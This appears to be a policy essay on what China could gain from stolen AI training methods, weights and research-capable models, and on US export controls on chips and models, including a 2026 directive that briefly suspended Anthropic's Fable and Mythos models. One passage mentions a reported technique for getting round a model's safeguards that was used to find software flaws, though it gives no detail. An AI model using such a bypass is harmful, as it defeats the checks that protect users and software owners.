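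The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) makes the general point that foreign innovations are hard to absorb without the tacit knowledge of the place where they arose. In AI, that knowledge moves mostly with people, and Chinese companies can legally hire researchers who have worked at American laboratories. A researcher who has watched several large training runs fail may be more useful than the complete code for a successful one.

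A secret also helps less if the receiving laboratory would soon have found it anyway. Copying got Soviet physicists to the bomb a few years sooner than their own route would have. A weak AI laboratory might need years to discover a method, but almost as long to learn to use a stolen version. A strong one could use it within days, but might have been only weeks from the same result. The largest savings probably come from findings that are quick to apply but expensive to discover, such as which methods still work at the largest scale.

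## Estimates of what stolen methods are worth

Better methods let a developer train an equally good model with less computing power, so the value of a stolen method can be expressed as the number of extra chips a developer would need to get the same benefit. Published estimates of how fast methods improve imply that a developer whose methods are seven months behind the leader's would gain as much from taking everything the leader knows as from having one and a half to six times as many chips. The range is wide because researchers disagree about the speed of improvement. A developer with few chips may not be able to get the full gain.

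### Effective compute

Researchers combine chips and methods in one quantity:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × physical compute

Efficiency is measured relative to an older method. If a new method needs one million chip-hours to produce a model that used to take two million, its efficiency is 2, and a developer gains as much by adopting it as by doubling its chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that "algorithmic" is a little misleading, because gains from better training data also count.

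Effective compute is a better measure of stolen training methods than of answers collected for distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. That apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, and distillation does not help a developer surpass the best teacher available.

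### How fast methods improve

Much later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and began with a known relationship between a model's error and its size:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the model's error in predicting the next token, N is its number of parameters and D is the amount of text it was trained on. E is the error that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that each year's new methods make a model behave as if N and D were larger by fixed factors, and estimated those factors from the data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so multiplying the two factors gives the yearly growth in efficiency. They found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months,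 with a 95 percent range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency per year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any time, which would mean that none could gain by stealing another's. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimate up to nine times the true growth rate.

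Newer studies mostly give higher figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a common capability scale and estimates how much less compute later models needed to reach the same level. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the minimum compute used to reach each score on the Artificial Analysis index fell. Its weighted average is 60× per year, and its median is 16×. This "catch-up" rate is the closest to a follower's situation, but tuning to benchmarks may inflate it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates and focuses mainly on the compute needed to run a model rather than train it.

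| Source | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, whose experiments are described below | 2.1 times | Sensitive to how they extrapolate |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 times | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Epoch AI's newsletter, author's best guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | 20 times | 2 to 200 |

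Much of the difficulty in estimating efficiency growth comes from small samples. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that gain would be a 244-million-fold increase in efficiency. The two companies presumably just had different methods, and a thief would exploit that difference.

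### Gains that appear only at large scale

A tenfold yearly gain would make a model like DeepSeek's V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. A writer for Epoch AI finds this hard to believe because the two designs are not that different. He or she suspects that better data and larger training runs explain much of the apparent gain.

The best evidence on the effect of scale comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). They trained small transformers and small LSTMs, the type of network that transformers replaced, and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same performance. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a harder level, which took more compute. Most other improvements they tested, such as newer activation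 functions, gave less than a twofold gain that did not appear to grow with scale.

Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, the study estimates a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012. The move from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text together accounted for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The exact total is not very reliable because the extrapolation covers a more than ten-thousandfold increase in compute. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which probably accounts for much of the recent secret know-how.

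If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the yearly figures may overstate what a thief can gain today. They show that a series of increasingly large transformers with a "mixture of experts" design appears to become 63 percent more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage when compared with ordinary transformers. Every serious developer already has transformers, so a rate measured against LSTMs is a poor measure of the value of this year's secrets.

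How much a thief benefits from a stolen method also depends on the scale of its training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* imagines a method that saves a factor of 2 in a training run of 10^15 operations and a factor of 1,000 in one of 10^25. If the saving grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would save a factor of about 540 when the leader saves 1,000.

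On the other hand, such a method is hard to find without a lot of chips, because it looks unimpressive in small tests. Stealing it would also spare the follower large tests that it might not have enough chips to run.

### A follower with a tenth of the chips

Suppose that a follower has a tenth of the leader's physical compute and uses methods that are seven months old. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, and the follower's methods are m months old, taking all of the leader's current methods multiplies the follower's effective compute by

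gain = g^(m/12)

If efficiency triples each year, stealing the leader's methods multiplies the follower's effective compute by 3^(7/12), or about 1.9. The leader's advantage in effective compute then falls from 19 times (10 × 1.9) to 10 times. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the gain is 3.8 and the advantage falls from 38 times to 10. The tenfold difference in chips remains even after complete theft, however fast methods improve.

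If the follower instead has a tenth of the leader's *effective* compute, the tenfold gap already includes the effect of its older methods. Stealing all of the leader's methods would then leave it about 5.3 times behind if efficiency triples each year, and about 2.6 times behind if efficiency grows tenfold each year.

These factors are easier to judge as time saved. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If the follower's compute grows that fast while efficiency triples each year, its effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and it would reach a 1.9-fold increase on its own in just under three months. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, it would reach the 3.8-fold increase in about four months.

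This is much less than the "years of AI progress" that theft or leakage could compress for an adversary, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, 2026). The report does not try to calculate the effect of any theft. A newcomer could gain years. If efficiency triples annually, a developer with three-year-old methods would gain a factor of 27, provided it had the people and chips to use what it took. A close follower has less to gain because it already knows most of what the leader knows.

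### Incomplete theft, delay and rediscovery

The example assumes that methods improve at a steady rate, that they work equally well at every scale and on the follower's chips, and that the follower gets all of them and uses them the same day. Relaxing the last two assumptions reduces the gain considerably:

| What the follower gets | Gain if efficiency triples each year | Gain if it grows tenfold each year |
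|---|---|---|
| Everything, used at once | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Half of the seven months' progress, used at once | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Everything, used after three months | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Half, used after three months, if its own work would have covered the same ground | 1.05 | 1.1 |

An insider usually sees only part of a laboratory's work, so the second row is more realistic than the first. Combining methods from different laboratories may reduce the gain further. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from each improvement they tested and got 21.7, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient. A stolen method may likewise overlap with something the follower already does.

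The third row allows three months for engineers to adapt the methods to their own software and chips and to learn skills that no document records. The follower would have kept improving during that time without the theft, so the stolen methods put it only four months ahead of where it would have been. If adapting the methods took seven months, they would be worth nothing.

Even if a follower can use stolen methods at once, the benefit lasts only until it would have discovered them itself. If it would have found them all within seven months, its 1.9-fold advantage over where it would have been without the theft shrinks to 1.4-fold after three and a half months and disappears by seven months. It can keep the advantage only by using the extra effective compute to discover something new, or by stealing again. A method that the follower would not have found for years could be worth far more, but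 such methods are probably rare among close competitors.

The tenfold difference in chips is also an assumption. Parrack roughly estimates the difference between a leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart at 3.5-fold. If the follower's methods are seven months old and efficiency triples each year, theft would reduce its disadvantage from 6.6-fold to 3.5-fold. The gain is the same 1.9-fold, but it makes up a larger part of the original gap.

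### Wider access and a higher frontier

How much the follower's gain is worth to a state depends on the state's aim. The framework in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) helps distinguish the aim of reaching a particular capability from that of overtaking the leader.

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of getting more performance from each dollar spent on compute. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is that a developer with a fixed budget can train a better model. The largest developers also benefit, so they usually reach new capabilities first and keep their lead while older capabilities spread.

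If the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 10, a method that doubles efficiency raises the follower to 20 units of effective compute, enough to reach a capability that needs 20. The same method raises the leader to 200 units, which keeps it ten times ahead and may let it find capabilities that nobody has seen before.

This assumes that both developers get the new method. If the leader keeps it secret, the leader has 200 units and the follower has 10, so the ratio doubles to 20. If the follower then steals the method, the ratio returns to 10. Pilz and colleagues observed in 2023 that frontier companies' methods increasingly spread only through leaks, independent discovery and employees changing jobs.

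The access effect may be enough for a government that wants a model that can find flaws in other countries' software. It will not be enough for one that wants its companies to overtake the leader, unless the leader stops improving or further improvement stops mattering. Pilz and colleagues call the second case a "performance ceiling" and give the example of reading handwritten digits, which programs have done with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s. Near a ceiling, stolen methods could close most of the practical gap, even if the leader kept ten times as many chips. But where rivals compete directly, as in automated trading, even a small remaining lead can be very valuable.

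### Methods compared with weights

A thief who takes the weights gets a finished model and benefits from all the compute the leader used to train it. In the example where the follower has a tenth of the leader's chips and efficiency triples each year, stolen weights would immediately give the follower a model trained with 19 times its own effective compute. At fifteenfold yearly growth, the follower would need about 13 months to train an equally good model itself, whereas stolen methods would save it three months. With Parrack's ratio of 3.5, the weights would save a little over eight months.

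Brass-Gershovich and colleagues nevertheless argue that some methods are strategically more valuable than any single model, because a developer can apply them to every model it trains afterwards. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A developer that obtained the technique before its publication would not have gained a model to use, but could have improved every model it trained later.

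| | Training methods | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate use | None until the thief trains or adapts a model | The thief can run and modify the model |
| Lasting use | May improve many later models | One model, which also reveals some of the methods behind it |
| Size | From a sentence to tens of thousands of lines of code | Probably several terabytes for a leading model |
| Detecting the theft | Hard, because methods also travel in conversation and memory | Easier, because the file is large and the owner can keep it on a few servers |
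| Loss of value | When the thief would have found the method, or when a better one replaces it | When the thief can train or download an equally good model |
| What the thief needs | Compute, data and skilled engineers | Enough chips to run the model |

The argument that stolen methods stay useful is strongest for methods that nobody else is about to find. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues themselves note that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks. Seven months of ordinary improvements would soon lose their value to a capable Chinese laboratory, which might gain more from stolen weights. The weights would also lose value quickly if an open-weight model of similar quality came out a few months later.

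Theft of methods is harder to detect than theft of weights, and that may matter more to a spy than their relative value. A company can watch for several terabytes leaving its servers, but it has little chance of noticing a sentence that an engineer repeats at a party. Outsiders may see no sign of the theft even after the thief has used the method. A state could therefore prefer to steal methods even when weights would help it more, because it could keep stealing them for years without losing its source.

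Stolen weights and methods also complement each other. The weights give the thief a strong starting point, and knowledge of the leader's reinforcement-learning methods would help it improve the model.

### When AI does the research

This section has so far treated a stolen model as a product. If models can do a large share of AI research, a stolen model's value also depends on the successors it can help build.

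METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best public evidence that this has begun to matter. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, the baseline period given in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

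The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic's redactions also prevent outsiders from checking much of METR's reasoning.

Faster research makes a lead of a given length more valuable. METR measured progress in what models can do, not efficiency. But if efficiency also began to improve twice as fast, the yearly gain would rise from threefold to ninefold, and a seven-month lead in methods would be worth a factor of 3.6 instead of 1.9.

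A few months might matter even more if the acceleration compounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that a naive extrapolation would then lead to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. A government that took this forecast seriously might accept much greater risks to obtain a leading model or the methods behind it, fearing that the leader's advantage could soon become permanent.

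Faster progress also makes stolen material go out of date sooner. If the pace doubles, a model or recipe is as outdated after three months as it used to be after six. This favours a spy who can keep delivering new methods over one who makes a single large theft.

The main reply to this argument is that AI systems doing research need chips. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, models AI research as a set of tasks and distinguishes two kinds of progress. "Capability" is the share of tasks AI can do at all, and "efficiency" is how much work it gets done on those tasks per unit of compute. A more capable model can take over more of the research, but if the number of chips stays the same, its copies are spread over more tasks and get less done on each. Greater efficiency has an effect like adding more copies.

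Tadepalli then asks when AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or people. Each kind of progress has to grow faster than the research effort behind it. For efficiency, the central estimate is

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The first number is the yearly growth of efficiency and the second is the yearly growth of research staff, both on a logarithmic scale. A result above 1 means the condition holds, and 1.07 is barely above it. Both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations with different plausible inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion in AI progress. A firmer result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations.

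The model suggests that stolen weights would raise the follower's capability at once, but its chip supply would limit how much research the copies could do. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips could run about a tenth as many AI researchers, even if it also stole the leader's methods for running them efficiently. If research speed grows with roughly the square root of compute, as Parrack estimates, the follower would work about a third as fast as the leader and start to fall behind again right after the theft.

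Tadepalli's model covers only the chips that run AI researchers. Developers also need chips for experiments and for training new models, which could hold a poorly equipped follower back further. If important methods work only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, a large AI research staff with few chips for experiments might not discover them. Epoch AI raises the possibility that AI researchers could get around this by making much of their progress through better training data and practice environments, which may depend less on the size of the training run.

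A follower short of chips would therefore gain less from stealing a model that can do AI research, but it would still gain something. A third of the leader's research speed might be much faster than its own engineers could manage alone. A country with plenty of chips but few experienced researchers would probably gain the most, because the stolen model could do the research it lacked the people for.

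## Export controls on chips, models and technical knowledge

A Chinese developer that obtained an American laboratory's methods would still need chips to use them, and the United States controls chips far more strictly than anything else in AI. As of December 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, or to foreign data centers that will rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. No comparable rule covers model weights or training methods. The US government has tried twice to control models, with a rule on weights that it never enforced and an order that kept Anthropic's two most advanced models from most users for 18 days in June. Supporters and critics of the chip controls both cite the small gap between the two countries in AI as evidence, but it cannot settle their argument because nobody knows how far behind China would be if its companies had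 been able to buy chips freely.

### Chips in China and chips for rent abroad

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has broadly controlled sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. For most of these chips it applies a "presumption of denial", so licence applicants should expect a refusal.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security made an exception for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows officials to judge applications to export these chips to China and Macau case by case. The exporter must show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before shipment. For each product, the exporter may ship to China and Macau no more than half the number it ships to American users.

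Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are still under the presumption of denial, but Congress may soon take the decision away from BIS. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the AI Overwatch Act, a bill that would bar their sale to China for at least 18 months. According to *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026), the annual defence bill now includes language from that act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act. Beijing had already objected in July, when *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported the plan to combine the three acts.

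A Chinese company can also use chips outside China. It might buy them through a foreign subsidiary, but the licence requirement still applies wherever the subsidiary operates, according to guidance from May described in Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Renting chips was easier because BIS had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia without importing any.

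A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this route. BIS wants the limits on remote access to match those on physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. BIS measures that power as total processing performance, or TPP, added up over all the chips involved:

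TPP of a chip = operations per second, in trillions × length of each number, in bits

An H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The rule's threshold is 12 million, or roughly 760 such chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips with the same peak speed, so a run of that size would be almost three times the threshold. An operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting the work between sites, because BIS adds together the TPP of data centers that share resources over a network.

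The rule also applies when a data center that already owns chips starts using them for Chinese customers. Operators that were serving such customers above the threshold before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The full effect on Chinese developers is therefore still to come.

| Transaction | American rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| H200-class chips from the United States to a customer in China | Licence, with case-by-case review under conditions |
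| Blackwell-class chips to China | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Advanced chips for an overseas data center that serves Chinese companies above the threshold | Licence |
| Advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand | Licence, except for qualifying companies with American headquarters |

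### The weight control that never took effect

In the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which created a worldwide system of chip licences and the first American control on model weights. The control covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS excluded published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones, so strong Chinese open-weight releases would have gradually reduced the number of American models covered.

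The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). A November 2026 rule formally removed the entry for model weights from the control list.

A licence requirement constrains the owners of model weights but not thieves, so the rule could have helped prevent theft only indirectly, by limiting where companies stored their models. Its removal did not make stealing weights any more lawful, but companies now face fewer federal restrictions on copying their weights to data centers abroad.

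### The June directive on Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a particular company needs a licence for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could access the Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

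The government was worried about hacking rather than the loss of training methods. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood that officials had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique was used to find a few minor, previously known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them too. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told Congress that the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risks.

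Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Because the regulation names particular countries, it is an odd basis for cutting off customers in Canada.

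It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user receives an answer and never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. Commerce might reply that distillation makes access equivalent to handing over the technology. But the regulations do not treat giving someone the machine-readable version of a program as a deemed export, even though an engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The experiments on distillation support the law review's argument more strongly for training recipes, which answers hardly reveal, than for training data. Congress is considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that some legislators doubt BIS already has it.

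On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later he withdrew the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. S&P Global describes the reversal as partial, but Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter of 30 June as saying that a licence is "no longer required" for exports of either model. The broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to conditions, including proactive work on security problems.

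No court ruled on the directive. A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued to overturn it but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has ways to limit the spread of their models, so the government has not given up the power it claimed.

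If an open-weight model of similar ability usually appears within three or four months, an order withholding a closed model delays foreign users by about that long. The delay is longer for some dangerous skills. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe a British and American test in which the open-weight Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of software attack on none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of about 20. They also note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to Fable and Mythos without warning, and suggest open-weight models as one way to prepare for another cut-off. Since most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, repeated use of model controls could bring Chinese developers new customers.

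### Deemed exports and published research

The rules on technical knowledge are older than the AI industry and can treat a conversation as an export. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an engineer from Shanghai, American law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. The company needs any licence it would need to send the technology there. The rule does not apply to American citizens or lawful permanent residents, wherever they were born. According to the Harvard Law Review, the person must also learn something from the exchange. Under guidance from 2016, being able to open a file or briefly seeing an item is not enough.

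A deemed export requires a licence only if the technology itself does. BIS controls the knowledge needed to make advanced chips, so a chip designer may well need a licence to work with a Chinese colleague. The control list does not appear to include reinforcement-learning recipes, data mixtures or the other methods behind frontier models, so a laboratory can generally teach them to a Chinese employee without a licence. Companies must still avoid providing unlisted technology to blacklisted organisations or for certain military uses.

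Export controls do not cover published information, so once a company has made a method available to the public without restrictions, anyone may take it to any country. Moonshot needed no licence to use Muon, a training method that Keller Jordan posted online. An American company can end any export control on one of its own methods by putting the details on its website. Harvard Law Review traces this exemption to the constitutional protection of free speech.

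Any control on training methods would therefore apply only to those that companies already keep secret. It would still let the government restrict what a company was willing to share, perhaps with a foreign partner or a research office abroad, but it would do little to stop an employee who was already breaking the company's rules.

### Why ideas are harder to license than chips

The most advanced chips come from a few factories, mostly in Taiwan. They are expensive, have serial numbers, and draw so much power that analysts can estimate how many a data center holds from photographs of the cooling equipment on its roof. A smuggler who wants ten thousand chips has to buy, ship, house and cool all of them.

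A training method has none of these properties. The sender keeps it after passing it on, and it can cross a border in a conversation. BIS would also have to decide which methods to list. Researchers propose far more methods than developers adopt, as Pan's count shows, and officials could not pick out the valuable ones without help from the laboratories that use them. Foreign developers could use a precise public list to learn what to look for, but companies would be unsure what they could discuss if the list were vague.

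The entry might also be out of date by the time it took effect, because some methods give a developer an advantage for only a few weeks. The numerical threshold in the chip rules, by contrast, can last for a year or more.

Licensing would hurt the laboratories, which employ many foreign researchers. Under the June directive, for example, Anthropic's foreign staff briefly lost access to models that their own company had built. A permanent rule on methods could drive some of these researchers to employers abroad, and they would take experience that was never written down.

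### China's controls on its own technology and staff

China restricts the export of its own AI technology through an official catalogue. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, the Chinese government added technologies to it including speech synthesis and software that recommends content based on users' data. A company that wants to sell restricted technology abroad needs preliminary approval before serious negotiations and a licence before the export. China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, also covers controlled items that a Chinese citizen or company provides to a foreigner, which resembles a "deemed export" under US rules.

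China's government has scrutinized companies that move abroad. When Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy Manus, an AI company that had relocated from China to Singapore, China's Commerce Ministry began examining whether the deal complied with rules on technology exports and overseas investment. The reported restrictions on individual researchers are less formal. They include official advice against travel to the United States and DeepSeek's parent company holding researchers' passports.

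China seems much less concerned about published work. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and several Chinese companies describe their training methods in more detail than their American rivals do. American laboratories can read about MiniMax's fix for numerical precision, for example. Beijing guards the people and some commercially important algorithms more closely than most of the methods that American developers might want to copy.

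### The argument over the gap

Supporters of chip controls argue that a company with fewer chips should make slower progress, because developers need computing power for experiments, for training and for serving customers. They infer that the American lead would be smaller, or would have disappeared, if China could buy chips freely. Theft and distillation weaken the controls because a Chinese company can obtain results that American companies produced with their own chips. Anthropic has used this argument to call for tighter rules.

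Distillation is a stronger argument for limiting access to models than for limiting access to chips. Training s1 took only 16 chips and less than half an hour, and no realistic chip control would prevent a company from doing the same. But chip controls can still limit how much a company gains from improving its model this way, because it needs chips for further reinforcement learning and many more to serve the model to millions of people.

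Critics argue that a company that can't buy enough chips will look for methods that need fewer, buy from Huawei, or copy its competitors. Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the controls a failure in May 2025, though his company has a large financial interest in that judgement. Critics also say that China's lag of only a few months after four years of controls shows that Chinese companies have found ways around them, while American chipmakers have lost customers.

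Some critics argue both that export controls have not slowed China and that they have forced its companies to copy. Both claims can be true only if copying, better methods and Chinese chips have together made up for everything the companies could not buy.

### What the gap would have been without controls

Both sides read the same number as an effect of the controls. That effect is a difference between two numbers:

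effect of controls = observed gap − gap without controls

The first number is known approximately. The second belongs to a history that did not happen. Suppose that the observed gap is four months, and consider three possibilities for what it would otherwise have been:

| If controls had never existed | Gap without controls | Observed gap | Effect of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| China would nearly have caught up | 1 month | 4 months | Added 3 months to the lead |
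| China would be where it is now | 4 months | 4 months | None |
| Chinese companies would have relied on imported chips and neglected efficient methods | 6 months | 4 months | Cut the lead by 2 months |

Supporters of the controls have the top row in mind, and critics have one of the other two. A more accurate measurement of the gap would not help either side. Even if Chinese companies drew level, a supporter could argue that they would be ahead without the controls. A ten-month gap would not prove the critics wrong, because China might have trailed by that much anyway.

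In the LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, the gap between US and Chinese models was smallest around January 2025, after Washington had tightened its chip rules several times. But DeepSeek had trained V3, the base for R1, on H800 chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rules and could legally sell to China until BIS extended the controls a year later. DeepSeek's success is therefore also poor evidence of how a Chinese company would do under the stricter rules that followed.

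### Chip supply and smuggling

The chip controls almost certainly reduce China's supply of computing power. Estimates of the American advantage range from about 7:1 to 9:1, and Huawei's expected output is a small fraction of Nvidia's. American companies' much higher investment also contributes to this difference.

Parrack's rough estimate implies that a Chinese laboratory working alone would complete 6.3 months of the leader's progress in a year. With twice as many chips, it would complete about 8.9 months, a gain of roughly two and a half months. The estimate leaves out everything the laboratory learns from others, and nobody knows whether Chinese companies would have doubled their chips without controls. But it suggests that the extra chips would matter when the whole gap with the leader is a few months.

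Smuggling makes the supply harder to estimate. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China during 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If most of those 140,000 chips were as powerful as an H100, they would provide more computing power than Cottier and Bye attribute to Huawei's entire Horinger site. At the low end of the range, smuggling would hardly affect China's total.

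More recent reports show that the problem persists but do not measure it. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that federal investigators are examining whether companies unlawfully rerouted chips, and that Commerce has restricted seven Asian firms. BIS has limited means to police the trade. S&P Global reported in July that BIS was asking Congress for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million, and had not added a name to its export blacklist since October 2025.

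Some of the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have used were shipped legally. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to a report that Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia. BIS had held since 2009 that renting computing power was not in itself an export. Morrison Foerster considers the November rule's assertions about the legality of such earlier deals contestable. Nash says the Trump administration approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies.

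The controls of 2022 to 2026 are a poor test of what strict controls would do, because Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad, buy some legally and obtain others from smugglers. These leaks help explain why the gap between American and Chinese AI stayed small, so the small gap is not evidence that China can do without American chips.

### Efficient methods, domestic chips and copying

Some Chinese companies have found ways to get more performance from fewer resources. DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention, for example, reduces memory use. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models with two to three trillion. The Business Times cited no independent test of that claim in its report.

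It is harder to show that scarcity caused these advances. American companies have the same commercial reason to make their models cheaper, and Google distils its large models into small ones despite having more chips than anyone. When a Chinese company publishes an efficient method, an American competitor can use it on many more chips, so scarcity might speed up progress everywhere without narrowing the gap.

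The controls have probably helped Huawei, since Chinese developers that cannot buy enough Nvidia chips have few other suppliers. But China was already investing heavily in its own chip industry before 2022, so the controls account only for growth beyond what would have happened anyway. Huawei's chips are not yet a full substitute, because they need more power for the same work, and DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on them in 2025. Even if the controls slow China considerably for the next three years, domestic supply could improve enough over ten to make them useless. Supporters who expect AI progress to be decisive within a few years may accept that trade-off, while critics who expect a longer competition have reason to reject it.

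The evidence that chip shortages cause copying is mixed. The alleged distillation campaigns began when Chinese companies were short of chips, and companies in that position have more to gain by replacing some of their reinforcement learning with another model's answers. But Meta, which has no shortage of chips, has distilled Chinese models, and a Chinese company that could buy as many chips as it liked would still save money by copying. Relaxing the controls might reduce distillation somewhat but would probably not stop it.

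### What developers say and when they release

Chinese developers have described the controls as an obstacle. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese magazine in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. His statement is more credible than a complaint to an American official would be, because he was admitting a difficulty to a Chinese audience.

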